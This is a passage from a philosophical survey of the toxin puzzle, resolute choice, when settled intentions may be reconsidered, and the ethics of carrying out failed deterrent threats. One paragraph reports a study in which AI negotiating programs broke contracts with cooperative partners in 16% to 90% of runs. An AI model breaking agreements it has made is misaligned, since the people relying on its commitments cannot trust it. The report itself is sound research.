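Resolute choice looks more attractive when the acts themselves bring the benefit. Verbeek imagines someone who inherits an uncle's wine cellar and then hears from her doctor that she will die within a year if she keeps drinking. On any evening, one more bottle would make almost no difference to her health, so she could empty the cellar by judging each bottle separately. If she sticks to a plan of never drinking, her abstinence keeps her alive. In Kavka's case, drinking the toxin does nothing to produce the million, so the success of resolute choice in the wine case is weak evidence for it there.

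### Whether people choose resolutely

In *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?*, Hey and Panaccione (2011) asked people to make two decisions in a row on how to allocate a sum of money, with a chance event between them. They classified the participants as resolute, sophisticated, naive or myopic (not looking ahead). Most were resolute, a smaller but significant number were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic.

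The proportions may depend on the experiment's design. In another experiment, which recorded people's valuations as well as their decisions, Hey found that most people were either naive or resolute, with the naive slightly more common, and that very few were sophisticated. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, include a separate category for people who maximize expected utility. In theory these people face no conflict, so they need no resolve to keep to a plan.

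The results count against the claim that real people can't choose resolutely. But nobody in Hey and Panaccione's experiment earned money by having a plan that someone else could detect, and keeping to an investment plan is much easier than drinking a toxin. A person may also keep to a plan without thinking about it again, which would be little evidence of whether she had a reason to.

### When a resolute person would keep an agreement

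Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, study AI programs that negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then perform them. They also prove a general result about resolute parties. Applied to the farmer, it says that he will adopt a plan to help, and his neighbour will accept the deal, if three conditions hold:

- Both men do better if both perform than with no deal.
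- The neighbour does worse if the farmer cheats him than with no deal.
- The neighbour knows the farmer's plan before he decides.

If the farmer plans to help, the neighbour sees this and accepts the deal, and both gain. If he plans to cheat, the neighbour sees this too and refuses, so the farmer gains nothing. Helping is therefore his best plan, and a resolute farmer carries it out.

Sajja and Zimmermann point out that the second condition fails when the cheating is mild. If the farmer plans to leave half a day early, the neighbour still gains from the deal and accepts it. The farmer then does better by planning to cheat a little than by planning to keep his word. Resolute choice therefore discourages serious breaches but permits small ones, which reputation or penalties may still have to prevent.

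A second theorem lets the neighbour cheat too, and shows that under similar conditions the farmer's best plan is to perform only if his neighbour does. The threat to stop performing has little force near the end of a contract, when hardly anything remains to withhold. But a breach planned for the last day can still deter the other party from agreeing if he can foresee it and it would leave him worse off than no deal.

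The AI programs tested were often far from resolute. They broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs. Instructions or incentives against cheating reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the programs also earned considerably less.

The theorems show which plan a resolute person would adopt. Since a resolute person is by definition someone who carries out the plan she has adopted, they cannot show that carrying it out is rational.

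### Levy on promises and plans

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, accepts that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, if one can, but denies that it is rational to drink it. In the first of two arguments for drinking that he examines, the woman's intention is a promise to herself, which she must now keep. Levy thinks the promise would create at most a practical obligation, since she made it purely for money and hurts nobody by breaking it. But such an obligation exists to serve her overall interests, as does her reason to avoid the illness, and in the afternoon pouring the toxin away serves those interests better.

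The second argument, which he attributes to Gauthier, is that intending to drink and then drinking is $990,000 better than doing neither, so drinking is rational too, as part of the better course of action.

Levy replies that even if this is the better course, it does not follow that drinking is better than pouring the toxin away. Gauthier also needs the principle that a rational course of action makes each of its parts rational. Levy notes that the course counts as rational because its results are better than those of the alternative. If results decide which course is rational, they should also decide which act is, and drinking has worse results than not drinking.

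Gauthier could reply that Levy has assumed acts have their own standard. An organizer may choose a lottery's rules for their good results, but nobody decides who has won by asking which winner would bring the best results. Gauthier can say that deliberation works similarly. The comparison shows that his position is coherent, but lotteries are useful only if everyone accepts the draw. The woman at the vial can ignore her way of deliberating this once without losing the money, so she still needs a reason to follow it. Levy's argument therefore creates a strong presumption against the principle but doesn't quite refute it.

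### Mintoff's revocable resolve

Mintoff is more sympathetic to the idea that an intention can make an act rational. He imagines that someone offers you $30 now to mow his lawn for ten weeks while he is away. Before you agree, you have no reason to mow it. Afterwards, nobody would call you irrational for mowing it, even though you already have the money. A duty to the owner could explain this, so Mintoff also uses an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel, who offers a nickel to anyone who now intends to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. It seems that a rational person could form this intention. Since rational people don't intend to do irrational things, Mintoff infers that handing over the pencil must have become rational.

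Sobel suspects that Gauthier's explanation amounts to magic, as if just intending an act could make it rational. Mintoff responds by looking for problems in the less mysterious explanations. One of these explanations is that a firm decision leaves a person psychologically unable to do anything else. Mintoff objects that her later movements would then no longer be intentional acts, so they would be neither rational nor irrational.

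Another explanation is that people value being steadfast, which gives them a new reason to do what they have decided. Mintoff objects that this would make them too stubborn. Suppose he thinks Route 101 and Route 280 are equally good ways to drive to San Francisco, and decides to take Route 101. He then learns that Route 280 has become slightly faster. He would have chosen it if he had known this earlier, and changing his mind has no drawbacks, so he should switch. But if he values steadfastness more than the time he would save, this explanation implies that he should stay on the slower road.

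Mintoff himself suggests that rational people can make decisions that are resolute but revocable. A person with this ability carries out her decision unless she finds a reason to reconsider it, such as a mistake or a change in circumstances. He thinks this would be as useful for agreements as an irrevocable decision, and less risky. You would keep mowing the lawn after getting the $30, but you could stop if you discovered that the mower was dangerous.

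Mintoff accepts that this ability would not seem to help with the toxin, because the woman would foresee at midnight that she ought to revoke her decision once the money had arrived. Yet the mower also has his money and would rather stay at home. If already having the benefit is a reason for her to reconsider, it should be one for him too. If it isn't, because both of them expected it all along, she has no more reason to reconsider than he does. The owner's reliance on the mower could explain the difference, but then the duty to another person supplies much of the reason to act that Mintoff wanted the intention to supply.

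### Whether a past benefit can be a reason now

The simplest objection to Gauthier and McClennen is that the million dollars is in the past. Suffering for it looks like sitting through a terrible film because one has already paid for the ticket.

Gauthier can use his definition of compatibility to answer the comparison with the film. He considers someone who buys a plane ticket to Boston, intending to use it. Staying at home is compatible with having bought the ticket, because she could have bought it without intending to fly. By his test, she should therefore stay at home if she now prefers to, and a bored filmgoer should leave the cinema for the same reason. The toxin case is different because the woman could not have intended to drink the toxin while planning to pour it away. In the test, the million shows only that her undertaking was not foolish, and her reason to drink is the undertaking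 itself.

People do accept some reasons that come from the past. In Levy's examples, having made a promise can justify keeping it, and having behaved badly can justify blame. But such reasons usually depend on what people owe one another. The farmer has taken five days of work from his neighbour, and many would say he owes the neighbour something in return, although Gauthier leaves this out of his argument. The woman owes the billionaire nothing, since he paid only for an intention and has received it, so her past undertaking is a much less familiar kind of reason.

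Gauthier's theory also requires her to do more than weigh this reason against the illness. He argues that nobody can give a sincere assurance while planning to treat breaking it as an option when the time comes, because someone who planned that would intend to break it if that seemed best. The same applies to the intention to drink, so she has to face the vial without asking whether it would now be better to pour it away.

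## When a settled intention may be reconsidered

Gauthier asks the woman with the vial not to reconsider whether to drink the toxin, even though she easily could. People do this every day in smaller matters. Someone who decided on Monday to catch the 8.15 on Friday walks to the station that morning without comparing trains again, and nobody thinks her unreasonable. Bratman and the philosopher Richard Holton both think that a past decision has some authority of this kind over a later choice, but neither thinks it is enough to make drinking the toxin rational for someone who has reconsidered.

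### Plans for people with little time

Bratman's view starts from people's limited time and attention and their need to coordinate. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives an example of how a plan helps. Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. He then compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, on speed, convenience and cost. His earlier plans determined which problem he had to solve and excluded one solution, but they did not favor either the cab or the bus. If he kept asking whether to fly on Sunday at all, he would also have to keep reconsidering everything he had arranged around the flight.

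A planner normally leaves her intentions alone, but new information can give her reason to reconsider them. If you have decided to go to the theatre and learn that it has burned down, you have to reconsider, because you can't rationally intend what you believe you can't do. If you learn that the play is even better than you thought, you don't need to. Harder cases involve news that counts somewhat against the plan, such as more expensive tickets or a string quartet playing nearby.

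Reconsidering can take time and upset arrangements. Suppose the quartet would be worth 5 more to you than the play, but working out whether to switch would set you back 8. If you reconsidered, you would change your mind and end up 3 worse off. Ideally you would reconsider only when it was worth the trouble, but you often can't find out whether it is without doing much of the reconsidering.

People therefore rely mostly on habits of reconsidering or not. For Bratman, such a habit is reasonable if it can be expected to serve a person's rational desires well enough in the long run. Staying with the play can then be reasonable even on a night when switching would have been worth the trouble, because the habit that kept you there is a good one. Some of the benefit comes through other people, since a friend who knows you rarely drop arrangements will be more willing to go out of her way to meet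 you for lunch.

#### When the habit plainly does harm

Some moral theories tell people to follow the most useful rules even when breaking one would plainly do more good. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart accused these theories of superstitious rule worship. Bratman wants to avoid a similar worship of habits, so he limits the cases that the habits govern. A person must reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to abandon it, even counting the trouble of rethinking it, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

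McClennen thinks Bratman's own reasoning also supports a habit of carrying out resolutions like the one to drink the toxin. If good long-run results make a habit reasonable, this one should be reasonable too, since a person who had it could win the million. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking would only make her ill, so she has to reconsider and should not drink.

Bratman concedes that a habit with no exception for obvious cases might sometimes have better results. His restriction therefore also rests on how odd it would be for someone to justify her habits by their results, see that following one now would clearly do harm, and follow it anyway. He suggests that an engineer designing an artificial planner would not have this problem. She could build in whichever strategy of reconsideration worked best overall, because she would only be choosing the strategy and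 would not have to justify each act to herself.

### A reward that looks larger close up

Temptation need not involve new information. A man who resolves in the morning to have one glass of wine at dinner may already know that someone will offer him a second. By dinner time, only his desire for it has changed.

Holton describes such changes with George Ainslie's idea that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward of size A that will arrive after a delay D has a present value of

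V = A/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1 and measure time in hours. A woman can take a reward of 6 at hour 8, or wait for a reward of 10 at hour 10. At hour 0, the larger reward is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the smaller one 6/9, or 0.67, so she plans to wait. At hour 8, she can have the smaller reward immediately, so it is worth its full 6. The larger one is still two hours away and is worth only 10/3, or 3.33.

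| Hour | Value of 6 at hour 8 | Value of 10 at hour 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

Her preference reverses at hour 6, although she has learned nothing since she made her plan. If she discounted rewards by a constant percentage per hour instead, the extra two hours would always reduce the larger reward by the same proportion, and her ranking would never change.

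A sophisticated chooser foresees the reversal, so she either settles for the 6 or pays for an external device that will make her wait. Bratman and Holton ask whether she could rationally just decide to wait and then do so.

### Whether one will be glad in the end

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers a diner whose preferences shift much as Ann's did over her second beer. The diner has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine, because a second would spoil his work after dinner, but when offered a second he briefly prefers to have it just this once.

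Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of the diner's one-glass policy even if he does reconsider it. But normally, a present preference for something else overrides this presumption, and to insist on the policy regardless would be "policy worship". Bratman's explanation of why the diner may still refuse the wine is that he knows he would later regret drinking it. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Holton divides Bratman's no-regret condition into two parts:

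1. If you stick to your resolution, you will be glad of it at the end of the plan.
2. If you don't stick to it, you will regret this at the end of the plan.

The temptation cases meet both parts of the condition and the toxin case meets neither:

| Resolution | If she keeps to it | If she abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| To wait for the larger reward | She has 10 and is glad she waited | She took 6 and wishes she had waited |
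| To drink the toxin, once the money has arrived | She is rich and ill, and wishes she had not drunk it | She is rich and well, and regrets nothing |

This also affects whether she can form the intention. According to a principle of Bratman's that Holton quotes, someone who rationally settles on an intention by deliberating does not also believe that she ought to abandon it later. The diner can meet this requirement in the morning, but the recipient of the billionaire's offer can't, because she already foresees at midnight that she should not drink when the time comes.

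Gauthier could object that she will be glad to have been someone who would drink the toxin, since that made her rich. But the no-regret condition compares drinking it with pouring it away that afternoon, and she has the million either way. Gauthier and McClennen reject this way of comparing the options, so the condition clarifies Bratman's disagreement with them more than it resolves it.

#### Why the later viewpoint should count

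It is not obvious why the diner's opinion at eleven o'clock should override his opinion at dinner. Bratman answers that planners normally identify with how they will see things later. This is plausible for the diner, who is protecting the work he wants to do that evening, but less plausible for someone who expects her outlook to get worse. A young doctor might decide to spend ten years working in a poor district, but expect to end up a cynic who thinks she wasted her time. Her expected regret seems a poor reason to abandon the plan now.

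Bratman also argues, without appealing to regret, that the diner's policy represents where he stands better than his preference at the table does. The policy organises his conduct over many evenings, while the preference concerns only one glass. But a judgement about a single occasion can be wiser than a policy, as when a man who has always refused help realises one evening that he needs it.

This argument might even support drinking the toxin. If a woman has a lifelong policy of doing whatever she has resolved to do, that policy also organises her conduct over time, while her wish to pour the toxin away concerns only one afternoon. Under the no-regret condition, she should still pour it away. Bratman leaves open exactly how his two arguments interact, and here they seem to conflict.

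Holton presents a case in which persistence is rational without meeting the no-regret condition. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. Whenever he is with one of them, he is convinced that she is the one and vows to stay with her, so neither woman can trust him. All three can see that he should commit to one of them and keep to it. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret ending up with either woman, and the second part of the condition fails. If he is discontented, he will have regrets either way, and the first part fails.

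Holton therefore treats regret as evidence of a substantial mistake, not as what makes it a mistake. The diner's expected regret matters because it suggests his judgement at the table is unreliable. This also explains the doctor's case, since she has reason to think her later regret will itself be unreliable.

The condition is also hard to apply to plans that have no natural end. The diner's policy has no last dinner, and a man who gives up smoking for good completes his plan only when he dies and can no longer be glad of it. We could choose an earlier time for him to look back, but the result may depend on which time we choose. He may regret refusing a cigarette an hour later but be glad of it after a year. We might fix this by asking which attitude would last. The smoker's resolution would then meet the condition, but the resolution to drink the toxin still would not, because someone who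 didn't drink it would never regret having stayed well.

### Leaving the question closed

Holton's account concentrates on what happens before a person reconsiders. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat inclinations she expects to have. Most intentions lack this purpose. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of intending to make pizza instead of pasta, which would be silly to call a resolution.

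For Holton, weakness of will is being too ready to abandon one's resolutions, which is different from acting against one's judgement. A man who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent, not weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he kept vowing to give it up and kept giving in to rare steaks. But sticking to a resolution can also be a fault. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one day, continuing would be mere stubbornness.

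Temptation can change what people believe as well as what they want. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton argues that these changes of belief need not be irrational. A smoker who has resolved to stop may see a cigarette and sincerely conclude that it would be best to have one more. It is then hard to see how he can rationally refuse, because he would be acting against his own judgement.

Holton's solution depends on whether the smoker reconsiders. If he does, concludes that it would be rational to smoke, and still refuses, he is irrational. If he never reconsiders, he need not be irrational, even if he would have decided to smoke had he thought about it, because he has not changed his judgement and so is not acting against it.

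Holton supports this with the example of a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. Its captain could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile. Because he expects further attacks that will need his attention, he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the time comes. If he reconsidered then, he might work out the exact position and rationally change his plan. But the plan is still rational, because he has good reason not to reconsider it.

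#### What this implies for the toxin

People often argue that the recipient of the billionaire's offer can't rationally intend to drink because she would change her mind if she reconsidered. As the captain's case shows, they must also establish that she ought to reconsider.

Holton thinks two rules about reconsidering intentions conflict here. The agent already has the money, so her intention has served its purpose, which is a reason to reconsider it. But she formed the resolution precisely to overcome her desire to avoid the illness, which is a reason not to reconsider. If she does reconsider, he thinks she should change her mind.

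Holton also doubts that she could choose to leave the question closed, because by the time she is deciding whether to reconsider, she is already reconsidering. She would need an ingrained habit, and toxin offers are too rare for anyone to develop one. To show that such a habit could be rational, he imagines a god who gives the necessities of life to people who intend to endure pointless suffering afterwards. Parents in that world would teach their children not to reopen these resolutions. He compares this to how we teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise.

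Parfit could agree that the habit would be worth having and still say that the suffering it led to was irrational. Holton's claim is harder to attack than Gauthier's because he does not say that drinking would still seem rational after an honest look at the reasons. But this also means he cannot help a woman who is already asking herself whether to drink.

#### Whether temptation can undermine the resolution itself

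In his later work, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do the act and another not to let temptation interfere with the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention just as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) finds a similar problem in accounts that replace the second intention with a desire, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any extra reasons for holding out seem insufficient. These objections threaten Holton's explanation of how people resist temptation, but they matter less to his claim that resisting without reconsidering can be rational.

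*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that someone who has already judged that he should smoke should attend to his disagreement with his own past judgement. If an equally well-informed friend disagreed with him, he would have some reason to doubt his conclusion. His judgement this morning also gives him some reason to doubt it, since he was equally well informed then and had no cigarette in front of him. The same approach gives the toxin drinker no reason to drink, because she does not disagree with her past self. She already thought last night that it would be better to pour the toxin away once the money had arrived.

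### Whether deciding can create a reason

Bratman uses "bootstrapping" for the idea that merely intending to do something could give a person a reason to do it. If this were possible, someone could give himself a reason to count the bricks in a wall just by deciding to count them. Any theory that gives past decisions authority has to avoid this result.

Holton illustrates the difficulty with a young, healthy smoker who ought to quit soon but would hardly be harmed by one more cigarette. Whether she can reasonably smoke this morning's cigarette appears to depend entirely on what she has resolved. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to forgo it, but if she has resolved to stop today, smoking it seems unreasonable.

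It is also puzzling how a past decision could bind anyone. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop gambling. Back at the table, he finds with anguish that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. He can cancel the resolution whenever he likes, as he could a promise to himself.

Philosophers have answered the bootstrapping objection in several ways:

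- **Breaking a resolution weakens the will.** The smoker has an ordinary reason to refuse the cigarette if giving in would damage her willpower or her confidence in it. Holton thinks this matters, but that it will not always outweigh the reasons for giving in.
- **A resolution is a reason not to reconsider.** This is Holton's main answer. He imagines a god who punishes people for correct long division. They could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid doing long division, which would not. Leaving a resolution closed is like avoiding the calculation.
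- **A past decision creates only a presumption.** For Bratman, anyone who wants to abandon a policy has to make a case against it, but the policy does not count as an additional reason when he weighs the options.
- **The authority comes from the original reasons.** Ferrero imagines a lecturer who decides to spill ink in tomorrow's class because it will illustrate her main point. Tomorrow she can rely on her memory of having thought this through, because the reasons that supported her decision still hold.
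- **Some resolutions do create reasons.** People who accept this usually add that the resolution must have been rational to form, which rules out the bricks. But the million dollars is an excellent reason to resolve to drink the toxin, so they need a further condition if they want to exclude that too.

Ferrero's answer works well for the toxin case, because the million was never a reason to drink the toxin. It works less well for the young smoker, whose reasons for quitting soon would support stopping next week as much as stopping today. Holton's answer works for her as long as she does not reconsider.

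Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises Bratman and Holton and explains the stability of intentions through narrative. On his view, someone who commits herself to a plan expects her later self to be "swept along" by the story of carrying it out. This captures something about what long projects feel like, but people can get swept along by bad plans too. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, thinks intentions should have a much more modest role in the theory of rationality, with actions taking the main role again.

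### What should reopen the question

Bratman's and Holton's accounts together give fairly practical rules, and the hardest part of applying them is telling a real discovery from an excuse. Holton holds that someone is not weak-willed if she abandons a resolution because she has become convinced that it rested on a false premise, even if the conviction is unreasonable. He makes an exception for convictions that are merely rationalisations produced by the desire she had resolved to resist. One way to check is to ask whether the discovery would have persuaded her when the temptation was still hours away. The same check helps to distinguish a lasting change in her values from a passing one.

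| What has happened since the decision | Example | Should she reconsider? |
|---|---|---|
| She has learned that she can't do the act | The theatre has burned down | Yes |
| New facts make another option clearly better, even counting the trouble of rethinking | A friend needs her at the hospital on the night of the play | Yes |
| She has found an error in her original reasoning | She misread the date of an exam and planned her week around it | Yes, if the error affects the decision |
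| Her values have changed in a lasting way | She no longer cares about the career she was training for | Yes |
| The resolution was trivial and keeping it is far harder than she expected | Two days without water | Yes |
| The purpose has been achieved and only the cost remains | The toxin, once the money has arrived | Yes for Bratman; for Holton the rules conflict, but if she does reconsider she should not drink |
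| She has learned something minor | The tickets cost slightly more | Usually not |
| The desire she expected has arrived | The second glass of wine | No |
| Time has passed, and she notices that she is free to change her mind | Sartre's gambler at the table | No |

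## Carrying out a threat that has failed

The woman with the vial in front of her already has her million dollars. With an assurance, too, the benefit comes before the costly act. But a person who makes a threat never has to carry it out if it succeeds. She faces the costly act only if the threat has failed, and then she has no benefit to set against it.

Gauthier illustrates this with a second story about farmers. Two neighbours share a lane to the public road and have always maintained it together. The neighbour whose farm lies further along proposes to stop, because he knows that the other farmer needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin. Suppose a good lane is worth 10 a year to each man and the upkeep costs 6, which they have been splitting:

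| | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| They share the upkeep | 7 | 7 |
| The farmer does it alone | 4 | 10 |
| Nobody does it | 0 | 0 |

If the neighbour believes the threat, he keeps helping, because he prefers 7 to 0, and the farmer gets 7 instead of 4. If the neighbour stops anyway, the farmer can carry out his threat and get nothing, or maintain the lane alone and get 4.

Gauthier calls something a "threat" only if carrying it out would leave both the target and the person who made it worse off. A man who says he won't help with his neighbour's harvest unless the neighbour helps with his is not making a threat in this sense, because he loses nothing by staying at home.

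### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Philosophers discussed failed threats mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. As Kroon recounts in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996), an influential group of strategists in the 1950s conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but still defended threatening one.

In his 1978 article, Kavka imagines a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival's nuclear attack. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. He calls this a special deterrent situation. A person is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

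1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. Having this intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence occurred anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

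The first condition excludes cases in which a bluff would be enough. Kavka thinks bluffing is usually promising, so he expects few real cases to meet all four conditions. But a bluff may fail if the defender is a poor liar, if a group makes the decision and word leaks out, or if the opponent knows her well.

In a later version of the argument, Kavka rewrote the third condition to require that the probabilities and amounts of harm, taken together, strongly favour having the intention. This allows a threat of much greater harm than the offence itself would cause, provided the threat is very unlikely to fail.

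### The three moral paradoxes

Kavka also assumes that when a catastrophe is at stake, one morally ought to do whatever has the best expected consequences. He limits this to acts that would prevent serious injustice and that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He hopes these limits make the assumption acceptable even to many people who think such killing is never permissible.

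His first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong. This conflicts with the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle is very plausible. If a man sets out to murder someone who dies of a heart attack before he arrives, we think no better of him. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it either. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly innocent just because no insult comes.

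Kavka replies that deterrent intentions are unusual because the defender forms hers to prevent the very situation in which she would act on it, and she may have no desire to retaliate. The man with the touchy temper has no such purpose. Judging an intention only by the intended act ignores the lives that the intention may save.

The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, even though forming it would be right. The moral reasons against retaliating are conclusive. A person who would retaliate either does not treat them as conclusive for her, in which case she is not good, or does treat them as conclusive and would act against them, in which case she is not rational. A vengeful person who wants to punish the attackers whatever the consequences can form the intention. So the right act is not always one that a good person would do.

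The defender could still try to become vengeful, and Kavka's third paradox is that it can be right for a good person to corrupt herself. Strategists had suggested handing control of the weapons to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful. Kavka points out that the defender's own future self could fill the same role. She might enter a re-education programme, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

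Kavka argues that a leader can bluff while she tries to become willing to retaliate. This is his answer to the objection that she would probably fail and so would do better just to bluff. He also considers a leader who is already vengeful enough to deter an attack, and who might be wrong to become less so.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can be justified in sacrificing her moral integrity, because if the sacrifice is justified, her integrity is intact. Kavka thinks this overlooks the passage of time. A person does no wrong by starting a justified process, but the process may make her a worse person later.

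### Two questions about retaliating

Kavka's paradoxes are mainly about morality. *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis 1984) distinguishes them from a similar paradox about whether an intention or an act serves a person's ends, whatever those ends are. A dictator who cares nothing for foreign civilians has no moral scruples about retaliating, but he may see that he would lose his last safe bunker if he did. A leader who could retaliate without sacrificing anything she wants might still have conclusive moral reasons not to. Lewis adds that the moral question and the question about ends have the same answer when a person's ends are morally good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them badly.

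Suppose that without a threat there is a 0.5 chance of an attack, which the defender would count as a loss of 100 by her own standards. If she is committed to retaliating, the chance falls to 0.01, but retaliating would mean a further loss of 900.

| | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Commitment to retaliate | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
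| A bluff that nobody sees through | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

In general, let A be the cost of an attack and R the further cost of retaliating, and suppose that commitment reduces the chance of an attack from p to q. Commitment is worthwhile when

q(A + R) < pA

q/p < A/(A + R).

With these losses, commitment has to cut the chance of an attack to less than a tenth of what it was, so q must be below 0.05.

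A perfect bluff would be better still. But suppose there is a chance d that the enemy sees through it and is then as likely to attack as if there had been no threat. Bluffing then has an expected loss of 1 + 49d. Once d is above about 18%, this loss is more than 10 and she needs a real intention.

Once the enemy has attacked, the chances of 0.5 and 0.01 no longer matter. She has already lost 100, and retaliating would raise her total loss to 1,000.

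### Gauthier in 1984

In his 1984 article on deterrence, Gauthier held that if it was rational to commit oneself to retaliating, it is rational to retaliate. As he later described this view, a person whose threat has failed need not carry it out if the circumstances are very different from those she had envisaged, or if she now thinks she never had a good reason for the threat. With the figures above, neither exception applies, so on this view she should carry out the threat and accept a loss of 1,000.

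Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some earlier step guarantees that the defender will carry out the threat. With a machine that retaliates automatically, for example, she faces a choice between expected losses of 50 and 10 and has no later decision to make. This supports building the machine, but Gauthier was also defending a person who can still choose whether to retaliate.

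### Lewis's reply

Gauthier objects that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis answers that he is judging two different acts. Today the defender forms the intention to retaliate, and tomorrow she would carry it out if the threat failed. In a genuine case of the paradox, forming the intention is right and retaliating is wrong, but forming the intention may, unfortunately, cause her to retaliate.

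Lewis does raise a difficulty for his own view. To intend to retaliate, the defender needs something that will move her to do it. If this is a desire to retaliate, then retaliating will satisfy a desire of hers, which seems to make it rational after all. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense. It would satisfy one desire that does not fit with the others, without serving her desires as a whole. (This is the gap that MacIntosh tries to close by having the leader revise all his preferences together.)

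The person is harder to judge. Someone who formed the intention to retaliate in order to protect her country is a benefactor, but she is now ready to commit a massacre for no purpose. Lewis has some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thinks people cannot separate from loyalty to those they love. But nuclear retaliation would mostly harm people who obey the enemy government out of fear and are its victims too. He concludes that she is a mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs an overall verdict on her.

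Lewis's argument is stronger than Gauthier's here. Once the two acts are separate, Gauthier needs a reason why the merits of the earlier one should carry over to the later one, and the charge of inconsistency does not provide one.

### Dworkin's position

In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) gives an everyday example of a rational commitment that can go wrong. A seller would accept $100, and a buyer who would pay up to $150 offers $110. The seller may do well to commit himself to refusing anything below $125. If the buyer still offers only $110, the seller would be better off taking it. Dworkin sees no difference in principle when the stakes are nuclear, though the gains are much less likely to justify the risk.

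He largely agrees with Lewis. Carrying out such a threat is irrational, but the person who does it may not be, since she is keeping a commitment that it was rational to make.

On the moral question, Dworkin thinks that what justifies making a threat does justify carrying it out. Suppose a government announces that anyone it catches driving drunk must pay into a fund for accident victims. Without the announcement, it would not be entitled to take money from drunk drivers who had injured nobody. But it is entitled to make the announcement, so it is also entitled to collect. The drivers knew the rule, had no right to drive drunk, and could have avoided paying by staying sober.

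Children and hospital patients in an enemy country have done nothing comparable, and they cannot prevent their leaders from attacking. Dworkin therefore thinks nobody is entitled to threaten them, and that this is why nobody is entitled to bomb them. He has a principled reason to reject both the threat and the act, whereas Kavka and Lewis allow that the threat could be right.

Dworkin also tries to show that the defender's intention matters morally, apart from the risk she creates. He compares two imaginary devices that each deflect half of an enemy's incoming missiles. The first sends them to the enemy's cities, and the second sends them back to their launch sites, which are often near cities. The expected number of deaths could be the same, but Dworkin permits only the second device. If the enemy evacuated its cities, a defender with the first device would have to aim at wherever the people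 had gone, because her plan depends on putting them at risk. If the enemy moved its launch sites to an empty desert, a defender with the second device would not need to change anything.

He admits that his view would also permit a device that happened to deflect missiles onto Switzerland. Some readers will take this as a reason to give more weight to the number of deaths and less to whether a plan depends on those deaths.

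### Why Gauthier changed his mind

By 1994, Gauthier no longer accepted his own defence of deterrence. He compared carrying out an undertaking with never having given it. By this test, the farmer should help with the second harvest, but carrying out a single threat that has failed normally does not pass. If the farmer had made no threat about the lane, his neighbour would have stopped helping and he would have maintained it alone, which is worth 4. If he carries out the threat, he gets 0. In the nuclear example, making no threat means losing 100, and carrying out the threat means losing 1,000.

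This result follows from Gauthier's definition of a threat, not from the particular numbers. Someone who makes a threat, as he defines it, undertakes to do something that is worse for her than putting up with what she is trying to prevent. Carrying it out could pass the test only if she had misjudged how bad one of the two options would be, for example if doing without the lane turned out easier than maintaining it.

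He abandoned his earlier view of threats for the same reason that he allowed the unlucky farmer to break his word. When the neighbour ignores the threat about the lane, the farmer learns that making it did him no good, whereas an assurance that brings the neighbour to the harvest has worked as the farmer hoped.

Dworkin wrote that a threat's failure alone cannot show that making it was a mistake, since failure was always possible. He is right that losing does not turn a good gamble into a bad one. But the defender also has to decide what to do after her threat fails, and its failure is relevant to that decision.

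A defender who accepts Gauthier's new position can foresee that she would not retaliate, so she cannot sincerely threaten to. If she can't bluff either, her expected loss is 50 instead of 10. Gauthier admitted some embarrassment, because he had defended deterrence more than once, but said he would not be altogether unhappy to have been wrong.

### Threats as part of a policy

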